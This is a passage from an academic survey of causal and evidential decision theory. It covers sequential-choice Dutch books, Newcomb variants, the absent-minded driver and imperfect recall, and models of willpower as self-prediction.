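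Once he has chosen, he is nearly sure that Death is in the same city. The bookmaker now offers him 0.5 for his promise to pay 3 if he survives. He accepts, because he expects to die. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 whether he lives or dies. Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help him, because he will get it whether or not he buys the ticket.

Demski concludes that an agent's U and V for an act should be equal if the act has a probability above zero. The less likely the act is, the less the bookmaker can win. For example, suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it has a 1% chance of taking one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking one box then has a U of $19,800 and a V of $990,000. A bookmaker offers a contract that pays the contents of the opaque box minus $19,800 if the agent takes one box, and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, the agent values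 the contract at $9,702, which is 1% of the difference between V and U. While it is choosing, the contract has a U of zero whichever act it considers, so it would sell the contract for much less. An agent certain of taking both boxes wouldn't pay anything for the contract.

A sophisticated agent would foresee selling the contract at a loss and refuse to buy it. The bookmaker would therefore have to make the second offer, as in Damascus, whether or not the agent had bought the contract.

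### Is the later self like another agent?

Schwarz answers Ahmed by comparing an agent's successive selves to different people, since each self controls only its own act. When two prisoners both confess, each would have been better off if both had stayed silent, but neither could have brought that about alone. In Newcomb Insurance, the agent who takes one box and bets "right" is in a similar position. The plan that dominates this one differs in both acts. Changing only the choice of boxes would lower the agent's expected payoff from $125 to $25, and changing only the bet would lower it to $75. The agent makes the best choice it can at each stage, so Schwarz can reject the sequential principle while keeping the principle for single acts.

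If the two stages happened at the same time, the agent would control both acts, and its only equilibrium would be a state of indecision worth $75. Schwarz therefore thinks that the rational plan for both stages may differ from the rational choice at each stage.

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* makes the comparison with the prisoners exact. In his variant of Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box holds $10 and the opaque box holds either $50 or a debt of $50. The bets are the same as before, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The earlier self thinks the $50 and the debt are equally likely, while the later self has learned which boxes it took. The first number in each cell is the plan's U for the earlier self, and the second is for the later self.

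| | Bet "right" | Bet "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| One box | −25, 55 | 25, 25 |
| Both boxes | −15, −15 | 35, −45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, and the later self by betting "right", whatever the other does. Together they lose $15 for certain, though both would have preferred the certain $25 from taking one box and betting "wrong". Spencer rejects CDT on other grounds, but he sees nothing irrational in either choice here.

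Demski's bets create the same kind of dilemma. The earlier self thinks buying the ticket gains 0.5 whatever happens later, and the later self thinks accepting the second offer gains 0.5 whatever happened earlier. Both would rather have made no bets than lose 0.5.

Gallow defends the $60 swap in a similar way, as a tragedy of the commons between an agent's successive selves. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that such a tragedy can't arise between people who all care only about the total, and both selves here want the largest payoff. His objection would be right if the selves also had the same beliefs, but in Spencer's table the later self knows what the earlier one did, so they end up in a dilemma despite having the same aim.

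Schwarz's own explanation is that the set-up favours evidential agents, much as Newcomb's problem does. Box A contains $0 if an infallible predictor expects the agent to pick A and keep it, but a debt of $100 if the predictor expects the agent to pick A and swap it for B. A causal agent who picks A therefore starts with a worse box. This explains why evidential agents do better, but a causal agent who pays to swap still gets $60 less than if it had picked its final box at the start.

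The defence fails for the $0.20 opt-out, as Spencer shows with a similar case, Two Rooms. Room 1 contains $35. In Room 2 the agent faces the Frustrater, with its $40 envelope and two boxes holding $100 between them. A causal agent knows that in Room 2 it would pass up the envelope and probably take an empty box. If the predictor is almost never wrong, entering Room 2 has a U close to $0, so the agent chooses the $35. Yet if the agent thinks each box is equally likely to hold the $100, both its selves assign a U of $50 to a plan to enter Room 2 and take a particular box, and $40 to a plan to enter and take the envelope. Both selves rank any plan for Room 2 above Room 1, so a conflict between them can't explain the choice.

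The same is true of the Adversarial Offer. Whatever the buyer believes on Monday, at least one box has a U of $0.50 or more, so refusing to pay and then buying that box is a better plan than paying $0.20. Refusing both offers, which has a U of $0, is also better than paying. He pays because he can't yet choose which box he will buy and expects to buy the wrong one. Spencer thinks that the agent in his case is right to protect itself in this way, and that its mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2. I find this the most damaging of the sequential arguments, because the causal agent pays to avoid a choice it would make by following CDT.

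### Would an agent that requires ratifiability refuse to buy?

Schwarz replies to Oesterheld and Conitzer that the buyer can't rationally decide to buy a box, because neither purchase is ratifiable. If he were sure he would buy either box, the other would look better. But declining isn't ratifiable either. If he were sure he would decline, each box would have at least a 75% chance of containing $3, and he would expect to gain at least $1.25 by buying one.

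According to Schwarz, the buyer should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, each box has an even chance of holding money, and the buyer makes $0.50 on average. In that case he shouldn't pay the $0.20, and he does better than an evidential buyer, who gets nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a similar defence, in which the buyer tosses a coin. The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects him to randomise, even if she can't predict how the coin will land. If the buyer is then sure he will randomise, he would rather not buy, so randomising isn't ratifiable.

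If the seller can foresee how indecision will end, no decision or state of indecision is stable. Schwarz thinks declining is still intuitively better than buying, but he could understand the view that no option is rationally required or forbidden. On that view, a buyer who expects to buy on Tuesday should pay on Monday, and Schwarz isn't sure how bad that would be.

Joyce and Arntzenius can't use this reply as it stands, because neither requires the chosen act to be ratifiable. At their equilibrium the two boxes have the same U, at least $0.50, and declining has probability zero. If the buyer then takes either box, he loses $0.25 on average.

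Requiring ratifiability helps less in the other cases. In Newcomb Insurance, each act in the dominated plan is ratifiable when the agent chooses it. In Gallow's case, paying to swap is the only ratifiable choice at the second stage. In Demski's case, neither city is ratifiable. If Death can't foresee how the traveller's indecision will end, the traveller still has an even chance of surviving after he has chosen a city. The second offer is then worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 to him, so he turns it down. But if Death can foresee how it will end, the traveller faces the same difficulty as the buyer.

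### Caution as a defence

Solomon's (2025) argument that a risk-averse causal agent can play safe against the Frustrater does not extend well to sequences. With his example of r(p) = p² and a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the agent is about 85% confident that it will take the envelope in Room 2. Room 2 is then worth only about $30 to the agent, so it still chooses the $35 in Room 1.

If the seller's mistakes in the Adversarial Offer are spread evenly over the other two options, a buyer with the same attitude to risk reaches equilibrium when he is about 95% likely to buy a box. On Monday he is even keener to opt out, because he values the gamble he expects to take at about −$0.80. In Gallow's case, swapping is still better for such an agent by 3 to 17, depending on how confident it is of keeping its box.

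Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another kind of caution. The buyer might assign a range of probabilities, rather than a single one, to each box containing money, and judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. Each box could then look likely to be empty, so he would buy neither and have no reason to opt out on Monday. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

This rule does badly in Newcomb Insurance, though. Taking one box could lose $75, so an agent with a wide enough range of probabilities takes both boxes and gets a guaranteed $25. Taking one box and betting "wrong" would have guaranteed $75. In Gallow's case, the agent still pays to swap, because swapping is better by $10 at every probability in the range.

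### Which principles of consistency survive?

Schwarz examines several versions of the natural idea that if a plan is rational to choose, it is also rational to carry out. He considers rational agents who have stable desires and learn nothing relevant between choices. A plan is "choosable" if the agent could rationally choose it if it could fix all its acts at once. Which versions hold depends on whether CDT permits every ratifiable option or only the best of them.

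| Principle | Any ratifiable option permitted | Only the best permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Each step of a choosable plan is rational when the agent reaches it | Holds if the agent knows what it would choose later | Fails |
| After the first steps, the rest of a choosable plan is still choosable | Holds | Fails |
| If a plan has the highest U now, each step has the highest U later | Fails | Fails |
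| Steps that are each rational make up a choosable plan | Fails | Fails |

The last principle fails in Newcomb Insurance, where the agent can rationally reach a dominated plan one step at a time. The third principle fails because a plan may have the highest U only while the agent expects not to follow it. For instance, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" looks best to an agent who expects to take one box. Once it has taken both, it no longer thinks the predictor expected it to take one, and betting "wrong" looks bad.

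Schwarz adds a coin to Newcomb Insurance to show how best-equilibrium CDT violates the first principle. The agent can let the coin choose between one box and both, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. If the agent chooses a whole plan, the only choosable one is to toss the coin and bet "wrong", which is worth $75. But an agent that makes the choices separately can take one box and bet "right", which is worth $125 at equilibrium. This agent would be worse off if it could bind itself to a plan, because the opaque box would then be less likely to contain the $100. Schwarz proves that, if the agent knows what it would choose later, best-equilibrium CDT violates the first principle only when being able to control the whole plan is bad news in this way.

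His counterexample to the second principle involves two buttons and an infallible predictor. If the predictor expected the agent to press only the first button, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. Otherwise, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing for anything else. The only choosable plan is to press both. Pressing only the first isn't ratifiable, because an agent sure of doing that would rather press neither. But once the agent has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer an option, so stopping there becomes ratifiable. Stopping is worth $12, compared with $10 for pressing both, so best-equilibrium CDT no longer allows the agent to press the second button.

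Middle Knowledge, the case of the two doors, shows why the first principle has a condition. Going left for $7 is the best plan but not the best act, because the agent doesn't know which box it would take if it went right. In *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)*, Schwarz points out that the conflict disappears if plans can be less specific. The plan to go right, without specifying a box, is worth $10, so going left is no longer the best plan. Going left is also not the best equilibrium, since an agent sure of going right and taking the black box would expect $10.

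The $0.20 opt-out reverses this case, because the box the buyer takes probably doesn't contain the money. Less specific plans help only partly here. The plan "refuse to pay, then buy some box" is worth −$0.25, which explains why opting out seems attractive, but refusing both offers is still worth $0.

In a comment on Schwarz's essay, Gallow argues that in his cycle only the plans without a swap are permissible at the start, yet CDT requires the agent to swap at the second stage. Schwarz replies that the agent should stay undecided between those plans, so none of them is choosable and the second principle doesn't apply. But Schwarz grants that the principle seems to fail if it also covers plans an agent may carry out without rationally choosing them. So the principle is less reassuring than it looks, since it holds here only because the agent can't settle on any plan.

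Gallow defends a related principle, that if you may pass up X when choosing between X, Y and Z, you may also pass it up when the alternative is to choose between Y and Z later. CDT appears to violate this because its rankings of pairs of boxes form a circle, with B better than A, C better than B and A better than C. Gallow argues that a choice between two boxes isn't simply part of the choice between all three if the third box completes such a circle. With that restriction, he shows that at least one causal theory, his own, never violates the principle, although the agent still pays the $60.

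When information arrives between choices, orthodox CDT can forbid an agent to look at free evidence if looking would be a sign of something bad. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, argues that a minimal version of CDT with a ratifiability requirement handles such cases better.

EDT isn't dynamically consistent either. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Before seeing the contents, an evidential agent would pay to commit to taking one box, but once it sees them, it takes both. Oesterheld and Conitzer think CDT's inconsistency is worse because it leads to a Dutch book, and because nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change of view.

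*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues more generally that, given the assumptions about belief behind these charges of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive conditions faces a similar problem. Inconsistency over time therefore does not by itself justify preferring EDT, and critics of CDT do better to rely on specific cases such as the opt-out.

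## What if the agent cannot tell which of its repeated choices it is making?

An agent that faces the same choice twice may not know whether this is the first time or the second. It may have forgotten the first occasion, or the two occasions may look the same. Game theorists call such an agent absent-minded. It can only adopt a policy that gives each act the same probability both times, so it can't plan to act one way the first time and another way the second.

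### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

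Always exiting pays 0 and always driving on pays 1, but he can do better by randomising. If he drives on with probability c at each exit, he gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c². Let W be the expected payoff of a policy, calculated before the trip:

W = 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

Tossing a coin at each exit gives 1.25. The best policy is to drive on with probability 2/3, which gives 4/3.

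Suppose the driver can't randomise and has decided to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on leads to the motel. He now wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he would have left at the first exit, so this must be the first exit and exiting would give him 0. That leads him back to driving on, and the same argument for exiting applies again.

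### Changing one choice at a time

A causal agent directly controls only its present act, so it should hold fixed what it does on other visits. It also needs probabilities for which visit this is. Piccione and Rubinstein propose a rule now known as generalised thirding, which weights each visit by how often it occurs under the policy. A driver who drives on with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. His probabilities for being at them are therefore 3/5 and 2/5, and:

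U(exit) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

U(drive on) = 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts have equal U, so he has no reason to depart from the policy. If c were lower, driving on would have the higher U, and if c were higher, exiting would.

This result depends on his changing only one choice. Suppose instead he could reset c for this exit and any later one. If a is his probability for being at the first exit, the best new value of c is (7a − 3)/(6a). When a is 3/5 this is 1/3, so he would abandon the best policy. The only policy he wouldn't want to revise is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19 in advance, so he does better if he can't control his later choices.

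### Why the best policy is always an equilibrium

A policy is a CDT equilibrium if, in every situation the agent may reach, each act the policy might select has the highest U. Here U is calculated using generalised thirding, assuming that the agent follows the policy on all other visits. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every policy that is best in advance is such an equilibrium.

The proof can be outlined with a formula from Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. Take a situation that the agent recognises but may visit more than once, and consider the rate at which W rises as the policy gives more probability to an act A there. A small increase makes A slightly more likely on each visit. The chance that it changes what the agent does on two visits at once is negligible, so the effects on single visits simply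 add up:

rate for A = Σ_h P(h) × (expected payoff of doing A on visit h and following the policy afterwards)

P(h) is the probability that visit h occurs. These probabilities add up to N, the expected number of visits, and generalised thirding gives visit h a probability of P(h) ÷ N. So:

rate for A = N × U(A)

A policy that is best in advance never selects an act A when another act, B, has a higher U. If it did, the rate would be higher for B, and moving a little probability from A to B would raise W, so the policy would not have been best. For the driver, N is 5/3 and U is 8/5 for both acts, so the rate for both is 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3.

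The converse fails because the proof considers only small changes, and an equilibrium may be worse than a very different policy. For example, suppose someone waits at each exit and offers the driver 1.5 to end the trip there. If the driver's policy is to refuse and to drive on with probability 2/3, accepting has a U of 1.5 and his other options have a U of 1.6. This policy is therefore an equilibrium, but it is worth only 4/3, while always accepting is worth 1.5.

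### Smoking without knowing the day

The same thing can happen to Ben, whose totals for smoking zero, one or two cigarettes over two days are 0, −2 and −1 when the harms are 0, 5 and 7. This time he can't tell which day it is and doesn't know what he does on the other day. If he smokes with probability p each day:

W = 2p(1 − p) × (−2) + p² × (−1) = 3p² − 4p

The causal calculation holds Ben's behaviour on the other day fixed, so it gives the same values as before, with p as his probability of smoking on the other day. U is p − 2 for smoking and −2p for abstaining, so smoking is better by 3p − 2. There are three equilibria: never smoking, always smoking, and smoking with probability 2/3, where the two acts are equally good. Their values in advance are 0, −1 and −4/3, so never smoking is the best, and smoking with probability 2/3 is the worst of all possible policies. Thirding matters little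 here, because Ben makes two choices whatever he does and each is equally likely to be the present one.

If Ben always smokes, he is right that abstaining on only one day would lower his total from −1 to −2. He would have to abstain on both days to do better, and his choice on either day alone can't bring that about. He doesn't face this problem under the other patterns of harm.

| Harm from 0, 1 and 2 cigarettes | W | CDT equilibria | Best policy |
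|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4 | 2p | p = 1 | p = 1, worth 2 |
| 0, 5, 7 | 3p² − 4p | p = 0, 2/3 or 1 | p = 0, worth 0 |
| 0, 1, 7 | 4p − 5p² | p = 0.4 | p = 0.4, worth 0.8 |

In the bottom row, if Ben remembered the first day, he could smoke on exactly one day and get 2. Without that memory he has to randomise, so he sometimes smokes on both days or neither. In the middle row, memory would help him by letting today's abstinence cause tomorrow's. Ben could also reach the best policy by using a rule for choosing among equilibria, such as Arntzenius's, but comparing the causal effects of single acts does not lead him to it.

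### What an evidential agent should believe about where it is

An evidential agent treats a change in what it does now as evidence that it makes the same change on every visit. An evidential Ben therefore compares abstaining on both days with smoking on both days, and abstains. An evidential driver treats each value of c as a policy for both exits and chooses c = 2/3. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that when there is only one situation to recognise, the EDT equilibria are exactly the policies that are best in advance.

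But EDT gives this result only with a different theory of self-location. The names of the theories come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Someone tosses a coin while Beauty is asleep. She wakes once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she forgets the first waking before the second. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, her probability for heads should be 1/3, because on average one in three wakings follows heads. "Halvers" say it should be 1/2.

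EDT needs generalised double halving, which gives each complete course of events its ordinary probability if the agent faces the choice at least once in it, with no extra weight if she faces it more often. For example, suppose Beauty can take a bet each time she wakes. The first bet in the table gains 3 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. The second, which matches one that Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, gains only 1.1 on heads.

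| How she values taking the bet | Gain 3 or lose 1 | Gain 1.1 or lose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In advance, as a policy | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| CDT with thirding | 0.33 | −0.3 |
| EDT with double halving | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| CDT with double halving | 1 | 0.05 |
| EDT with thirding | −0.33 | −0.97 |

If the coin landed tails, she loses the bet twice. A causal thirder accounts for this by giving tails more probability, and an evidential halver does so by counting both losses. An evidential thirder turns down a good bet because she makes both adjustments, and a causal halver takes a bad bet because she makes neither.

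The driver's case shows the same mismatch. With double halving, a driver who follows the best policy, driving on with probability 2/3, assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. Driving on then has a U of 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so a causal driver would abandon the policy. An evidential driver who used thirding would give too much weight to trips with two visits. He would drive on with probability about 0.53 and average about 1.28.

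Tewolde and colleagues (2023) prove that, with the right beliefs for each theory, every policy that is best in advance is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Neither statement holds in reverse. Suppose the driver's home is at a third exit and worth 6, and everywhere else is worth 0. Always exiting is a CDT equilibrium worth 0, because driving on once would only take him to the second exit, where he would leave. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because tossing a coin at every exit would give him 0.75 on average.

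EDT equilibria can also be poor if the agent recognises more than one situation. Suppose Ben has a calendar, so he knows which day it is but still doesn't know what he does on the other day. His policy now has a separate probability for each day. In this framework, changing what he does on Monday is no evidence of a change on Tuesday, so smoking on both days is an equilibrium under EDT as well as CDT. More generally, the two kinds of equilibrium are the same whenever no one is absent-minded, and *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) extends this result to a stricter kind of equilibrium for several players.

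If Ben followed evidential decision theory (EDT) and thought that his temperament linked his choices on the two days, he would still abstain. So the calendar matters only because the framework allows no evidential link between different situations. That assumption makes the mathematics easier, but defenders of EDT have no reason to accept it in general.

### Is it reasonable to treat a change as a one-off?

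Several economists answered the driver's paradox by denying that he controls what he does at the other exit. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that he can choose his action only at the exit where he is, which leads to the equilibrium described above. Itzhak Gilboa represented the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to reach an exit first. The best policy is an equilibrium between them, but so is having one agent always exit and the other always drive on. This second equilibrium is worth 2, which no absent-minded driver can achieve.

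In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein say they still have no firm view about the solution. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" could lead someone to believe that changing their action is no evidence about what they will do in identical circumstances. They see no reason to rule out from the start a driver who considers changing his plan for later exits too.

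A causal theorist can answer part of this question. Like Susan, the driver can admit the correlation and still ignore it when he compares acts. If he follows the best policy by tossing a biased coin at each exit, exiting now is no evidence about the other visit. The question is harder to answer in the case where Ben always smokes. If he found himself abstaining, he should suspect that he also abstains on the other day, which would make abstaining look better than before.

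Thirding lets a causal agent compare single acts correctly, but it is a poor guide to what the whole trip is worth. Under thirding, the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, although he was certain to reach one. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed that he would therefore refuse, at the exit, an offer that he thought fair in the bar. His valuation rises because thirding gives double weight to trips on which he passes the first exit, and these have the better payoffs. With double halving, the two valuations agree.

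### Could the agent be inside the prediction?

The driver's equilibrium has been used to reconcile CDT with taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by running a perfect simulation of the agent. An agent looking at the boxes can't tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. If it is the simulated one, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real agent's box. If the agent gives each possibility a probability of 0.5 and cares only about what the real agent gets, the expected utility U of taking one box is higher than that of taking both by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

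Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine the limits of this approach, beginning with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The predictor could reach that accuracy by tossing a coin, then either simulating the agent or choosing at random whether to fill the box. Under thirding, the agent assigns probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so taking one box still has the higher expected payoff, by about $332,667.

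Other links are harder to treat as simulations. In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma, but Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if neither does, 5 if only Theodora does and 0 if only she does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability:

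F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, each time she chose, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and, with probability 5/6, did what most of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. Over two choices there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being real. The CDT equilibria are then to cooperate with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. The last is the best policy, worth about 2.19, but the middle one is the worst available, as in Ben's case.

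An exact model of this kind exists only for certain polynomial functions. Cooper and colleagues therefore generalise thirding to work without simulations. In their version, the probability the agent assigns to being some other part of the world depends partly on how strongly that part's behaviour responds to a small change in the agent's policy. They prove that if all these responses are smooth, every policy that is best in advance is again a CDT equilibrium. This may fail if a response can jump. They construct a problem in which CDT rejects the best policy under any theory of self-location that meets two modest conditions: the agent must think it could be any exact copy of itself that might exist, and must not think it could be somewhere that is certain not to occur.

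This helps CDT only to a limited extent. Cooper and colleagues define "best in advance" evidentially, by how well things go given that the agent has a policy. If the predictor had based its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal agent planning at any later time would still commit to taking both boxes. It would commit to taking one only if it assigned some probability to being part of the prediction. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that will act exactly as it does. That is plausible for a detailed simulation, which might have the same thoughts as the agent, but much less plausible for a DNA test, since the agent can be quite sure it isn't one.

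### Do equilibria exist, and how hard are they to find?

A single agent in a finite problem always has a best policy, so it always has both a CDT and an EDT equilibrium. With several players, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove that a CDT equilibrium always exists, but Tewolde et al. (2024) show that an EDT equilibrium may not.

In a simplified version of the penalty shoot-out, an absent-minded player must choose left or right twice, and scores only if she makes the same choice both times and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she always chooses one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way and she should switch. If both players choose at random, she scores a quarter of the time. An evidential player would then rather always choose left, which would raise her chance of scoring to a half. A causal player considers changing only one of her two choices, which would gain her nothing, so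 random choice by both players is a CDT equilibrium.

CDT equilibria are also easier to compute. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every large problem efficiently. But a computer can find an approximate CDT equilibrium for one agent by repeatedly adjusting the policy in a direction that raises W, and the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the problem and the precision required. For EDT, a comparable guarantee is known only if the number of acts in each situation is limited, and probably none exists without that limit.

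Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. It makes an equilibrium easier to find, but that equilibrium may not be a good one. In Ben's problem, a method that keeps raising W will end at never smoking if it starts with p at 0.6, and at always smoking if it starts at 0.7. They showed in 2023 that even deciding whether some CDT equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard.

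Poor equilibria may be less common in practice than these examples suggest. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 61 problems, some with millions of decision points. Some of the problems involved agents that can't distinguish a test from real use, or that must forget private information. A commercial solver that searches for the best policy finished on only 28% of the 61 problems. A version of regret matching, which shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, reached a CDT equilibrium on 90%.

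In the main results, the faster methods found an optimal policy whenever the solver established the best possible value. But those were the smaller problems, and Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all the faster methods settle on an equilibrium that can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

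## Can expecting to repeat a choice be a reason to resist temptation now?

An absent-minded agent has to treat its repeated choices alike because it can't tell them apart. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks that people with good memories can also gain by treating their repeated choices alike, and that this is how willpower normally works. Someone who sees today's choice as a test case for a whole series of choices may resist a temptation they would give in to if it came only once. In *"Eyes open" self-control*, Ainslie calls this "recursive self-prediction", because what people expect of themselves affects what they do, which then affects what they expect.

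### Valuing a whole series

Ainslie starts from how people discount delayed rewards. A reward seems to lose value quickly at first and more slowly as the delay grows, and a hyperbolic curve describes this pattern. In a simple version, a reward of size A that is D days away has a present value of A ÷ (1 + D).

Suppose a cigarette is worth 5 to Nina now, and abstaining would bring her a benefit worth 10 in two days. That benefit is worth 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33 to her now, so she smokes. Ten days earlier she would have preferred to abstain, because the cigarette was then worth 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45 and the benefit 10 ÷ 13 = 0.77.

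Now suppose she faces this choice ten times, once every five days, and has to choose once for the whole series. The table shows rounded present values.

| | First choice | Other nine | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 5 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| Abstain | 3.33 | 4.37 | 7.71 |

Smoking is better only in the first of the ten comparisons, and the other nine together outweigh it. With only eight choices, the later ones would not outweigh the first. This result depends on the shape of the discount curve. If rewards lost a fixed fraction of their value for each day of delay, the cigarette's value relative to the benefit's would be the same however far off both were, so someone who preferred the first cigarette would prefer all ten.

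In real life Nina can choose separately on each occasion. Smoking today and abstaining on the other nine occasions is worth 5 + 4.37 = 9.37, which is better than either row of the table, and she can make the same case for an exception every time. Ainslie answers that she won't believe it is an exception. If she smokes today, she will expect to smoke next time too, and so she will lose the prospect of the benefits of abstaining throughout the series.

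### Is a lapse a cause or a sign?

Suppose Nina's probability of abstaining on each later occasion is higher by d if she abstains today than if she smokes. Smoking today gains her 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. Abstaining instead of smoking on all nine later occasions would gain her 4.37 − 2.56 = 1.81. Abstaining today is therefore better only if 1.81 × d is more than 1.67, so d must be above 0.92. With a hundred choices instead of ten, d would have to be above 0.41.

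EDT counts the whole of d, and CDT only the part that today's act would bring about. If a stable temperament explains all of it, smoking has the higher U by 1.67, however sure Nina is that she will repeat today's choice. Expecting to repeat a choice is therefore no reason, by itself, for a causal agent like Nina to resist. (It could be one if a second cigarette did less harm than the first, as in one of Ben's cases.)

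A lapse may also cause later lapses. It can lower Nina's trust in herself, and someone who expects to fail has little reason to try. In *Willpower and Personal Rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) find Ainslie "elusive" about why giving in today should make giving in tomorrow more likely, but they think his remarks suggest that people are learning how strong their will is. A causal decision theorist can accept this part of his account.

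John Monterosso and Ainslie imagine a smoker who is trying to quit. An angel tells her that, whatever she does now, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow or, in another version, that she will never smoke again. In both versions, she seems to have no reason to turn down today's cigarette. Monterosso and Ainslie conclude that today's choice matters as a precedent, and only while her future smoking is in doubt.

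But the angel's news rules out both a causal and an evidential link, so the case doesn't show which link gave her a reason. We could separate the two by having the angel say that she will choose tomorrow as she chooses today, but only because both choices come from her temperament. With enough later choices at stake, she would then have a reason to abstain under EDT but not under CDT.

Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Gold (2013) applies the comparison to smoking in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*. Today's self has to go without, while later selves get much of the benefit, so each self would most like to smoke now and have the others abstain. If the series has a known last choice, backward induction leads to smoking every time, because the last self has no later self to influence.

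If the series of choices has no known end, Nina might abstain because she expects one lapse to lead to smoking forever. Bénabou and Tirole object that an explanation based on this threat alone would fit almost any pattern of behaviour, because the endless game has infinitely many equilibria. They also point out that a person who has lapsed can excuse the lapse and go back to abstaining.

Gold's own solution is "team reasoning". Nina asks what she should do as a person who exists over time, finds the best combination of acts for all her selves, and does today's part of it. This resembles resolute choice, and CDT can't endorse it because today's act doesn't cause the rest of the combination.

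It is uncertain whether people reason in any of these ways. Bulley and Schacter (2022) assume that people don't consistently think through such choices as a bargain between selves. They note that Ainslie thinks the bargaining can happen outside awareness, and they ask for a clearer account of the mechanism.

### Personal rules as a reputation with oneself

Bénabou and Tirole formalize the causal story. In their model, a person learns how strong her will is only when a craving comes. Later she remembers what she did but not how strong the craving felt, so she must judge her will by her actions.

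Suppose the model describes Nina's weekend. Each morning she can smoke straight away, which is worth 2, or try to hold out. If she tries, she has a craving in the afternoon. Holding out then costs her 3 and brings a later benefit of 10, while giving in is worth 4. At the time, the cost feels like 3 if her will is strong and 7 if it is weak. The morning cigarette also tempts her, and feels worth 5 rather than 2 when she can have it at once.

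On Sunday afternoon, she has no later self whose beliefs her choice could affect. If her will is strong, she holds out, because 10 − 3 is more than 4. If it is weak, she gives up, because 10 − 7 is less than 4. On Sunday morning, trying is therefore worth 7 if she is strong and 4 if she is weak. Not trying is worth 5, so she will try only if her probability of being strong is above 1/3, since 7 × 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 5.

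On Saturday afternoon, a weak-willed Nina would feel better off by 1 if she gave up. But on Sunday she would remember the lapse, conclude that she is weak and not even try, which would leave her with 2 instead of 4. So she holds out on Saturday to protect her reputation with herself, if she began the weekend with a probability above 1/3 of being strong.

The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each self does what it judges best, given its beliefs and what the later selves would do. Its beliefs follow from the earlier selves' strategies by Bayes's rule wherever that rule applies.

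If Nina starts with a probability of only 0.2 of being strong, she can't hold out every time in equilibrium. She would then learn nothing from holding out, so her probability would stay at 0.2 and she wouldn't try on Sunday. Instead, a weak-willed Nina holds out on Saturday half the time. A Saturday without a lapse then raises her probability of being strong to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3. This leaves her indifferent about trying on Sunday, and she tries half the time. The expected loss from a lapse is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals what she would gain by giving up.

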